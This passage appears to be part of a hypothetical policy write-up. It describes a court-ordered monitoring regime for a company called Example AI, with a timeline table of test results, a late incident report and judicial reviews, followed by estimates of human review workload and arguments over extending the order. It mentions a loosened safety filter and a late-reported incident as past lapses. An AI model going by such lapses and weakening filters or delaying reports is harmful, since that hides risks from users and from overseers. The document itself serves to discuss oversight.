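| 6 | Example AI reports a serious incident 11 days late | Gives the monitor direct access to the incident log |
| 8 | A second new model fails in 3 of 2,000 conversations | Approves it; returns to monthly short tests |
| 11 | A third new model fails in 4 of 2,000 conversations | Approves it |
| 12 | The judge holds a review after a clean short test | Extends the order for six months |

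The twelve short tests and five full tests after Pal's return add up to 16,000 conversations. If two clinicians each spend ten minutes on every conversation, they will need about 5,300 hours in total, roughly a year of full-time work for three people. A large developer could easily afford that. If the developer is small, the judge could allow a program to do the first reading.

At the 12-month review, Example AI would argue that three new models had passed on the first attempt. The state would point to the loosened filter and the late report. Both problems happened in the first half of the year, and later results were good, so a short extension seems fairer than a new two-year term. The order could then expire automatically if the next new model passes and Example AI reports every incident on time.
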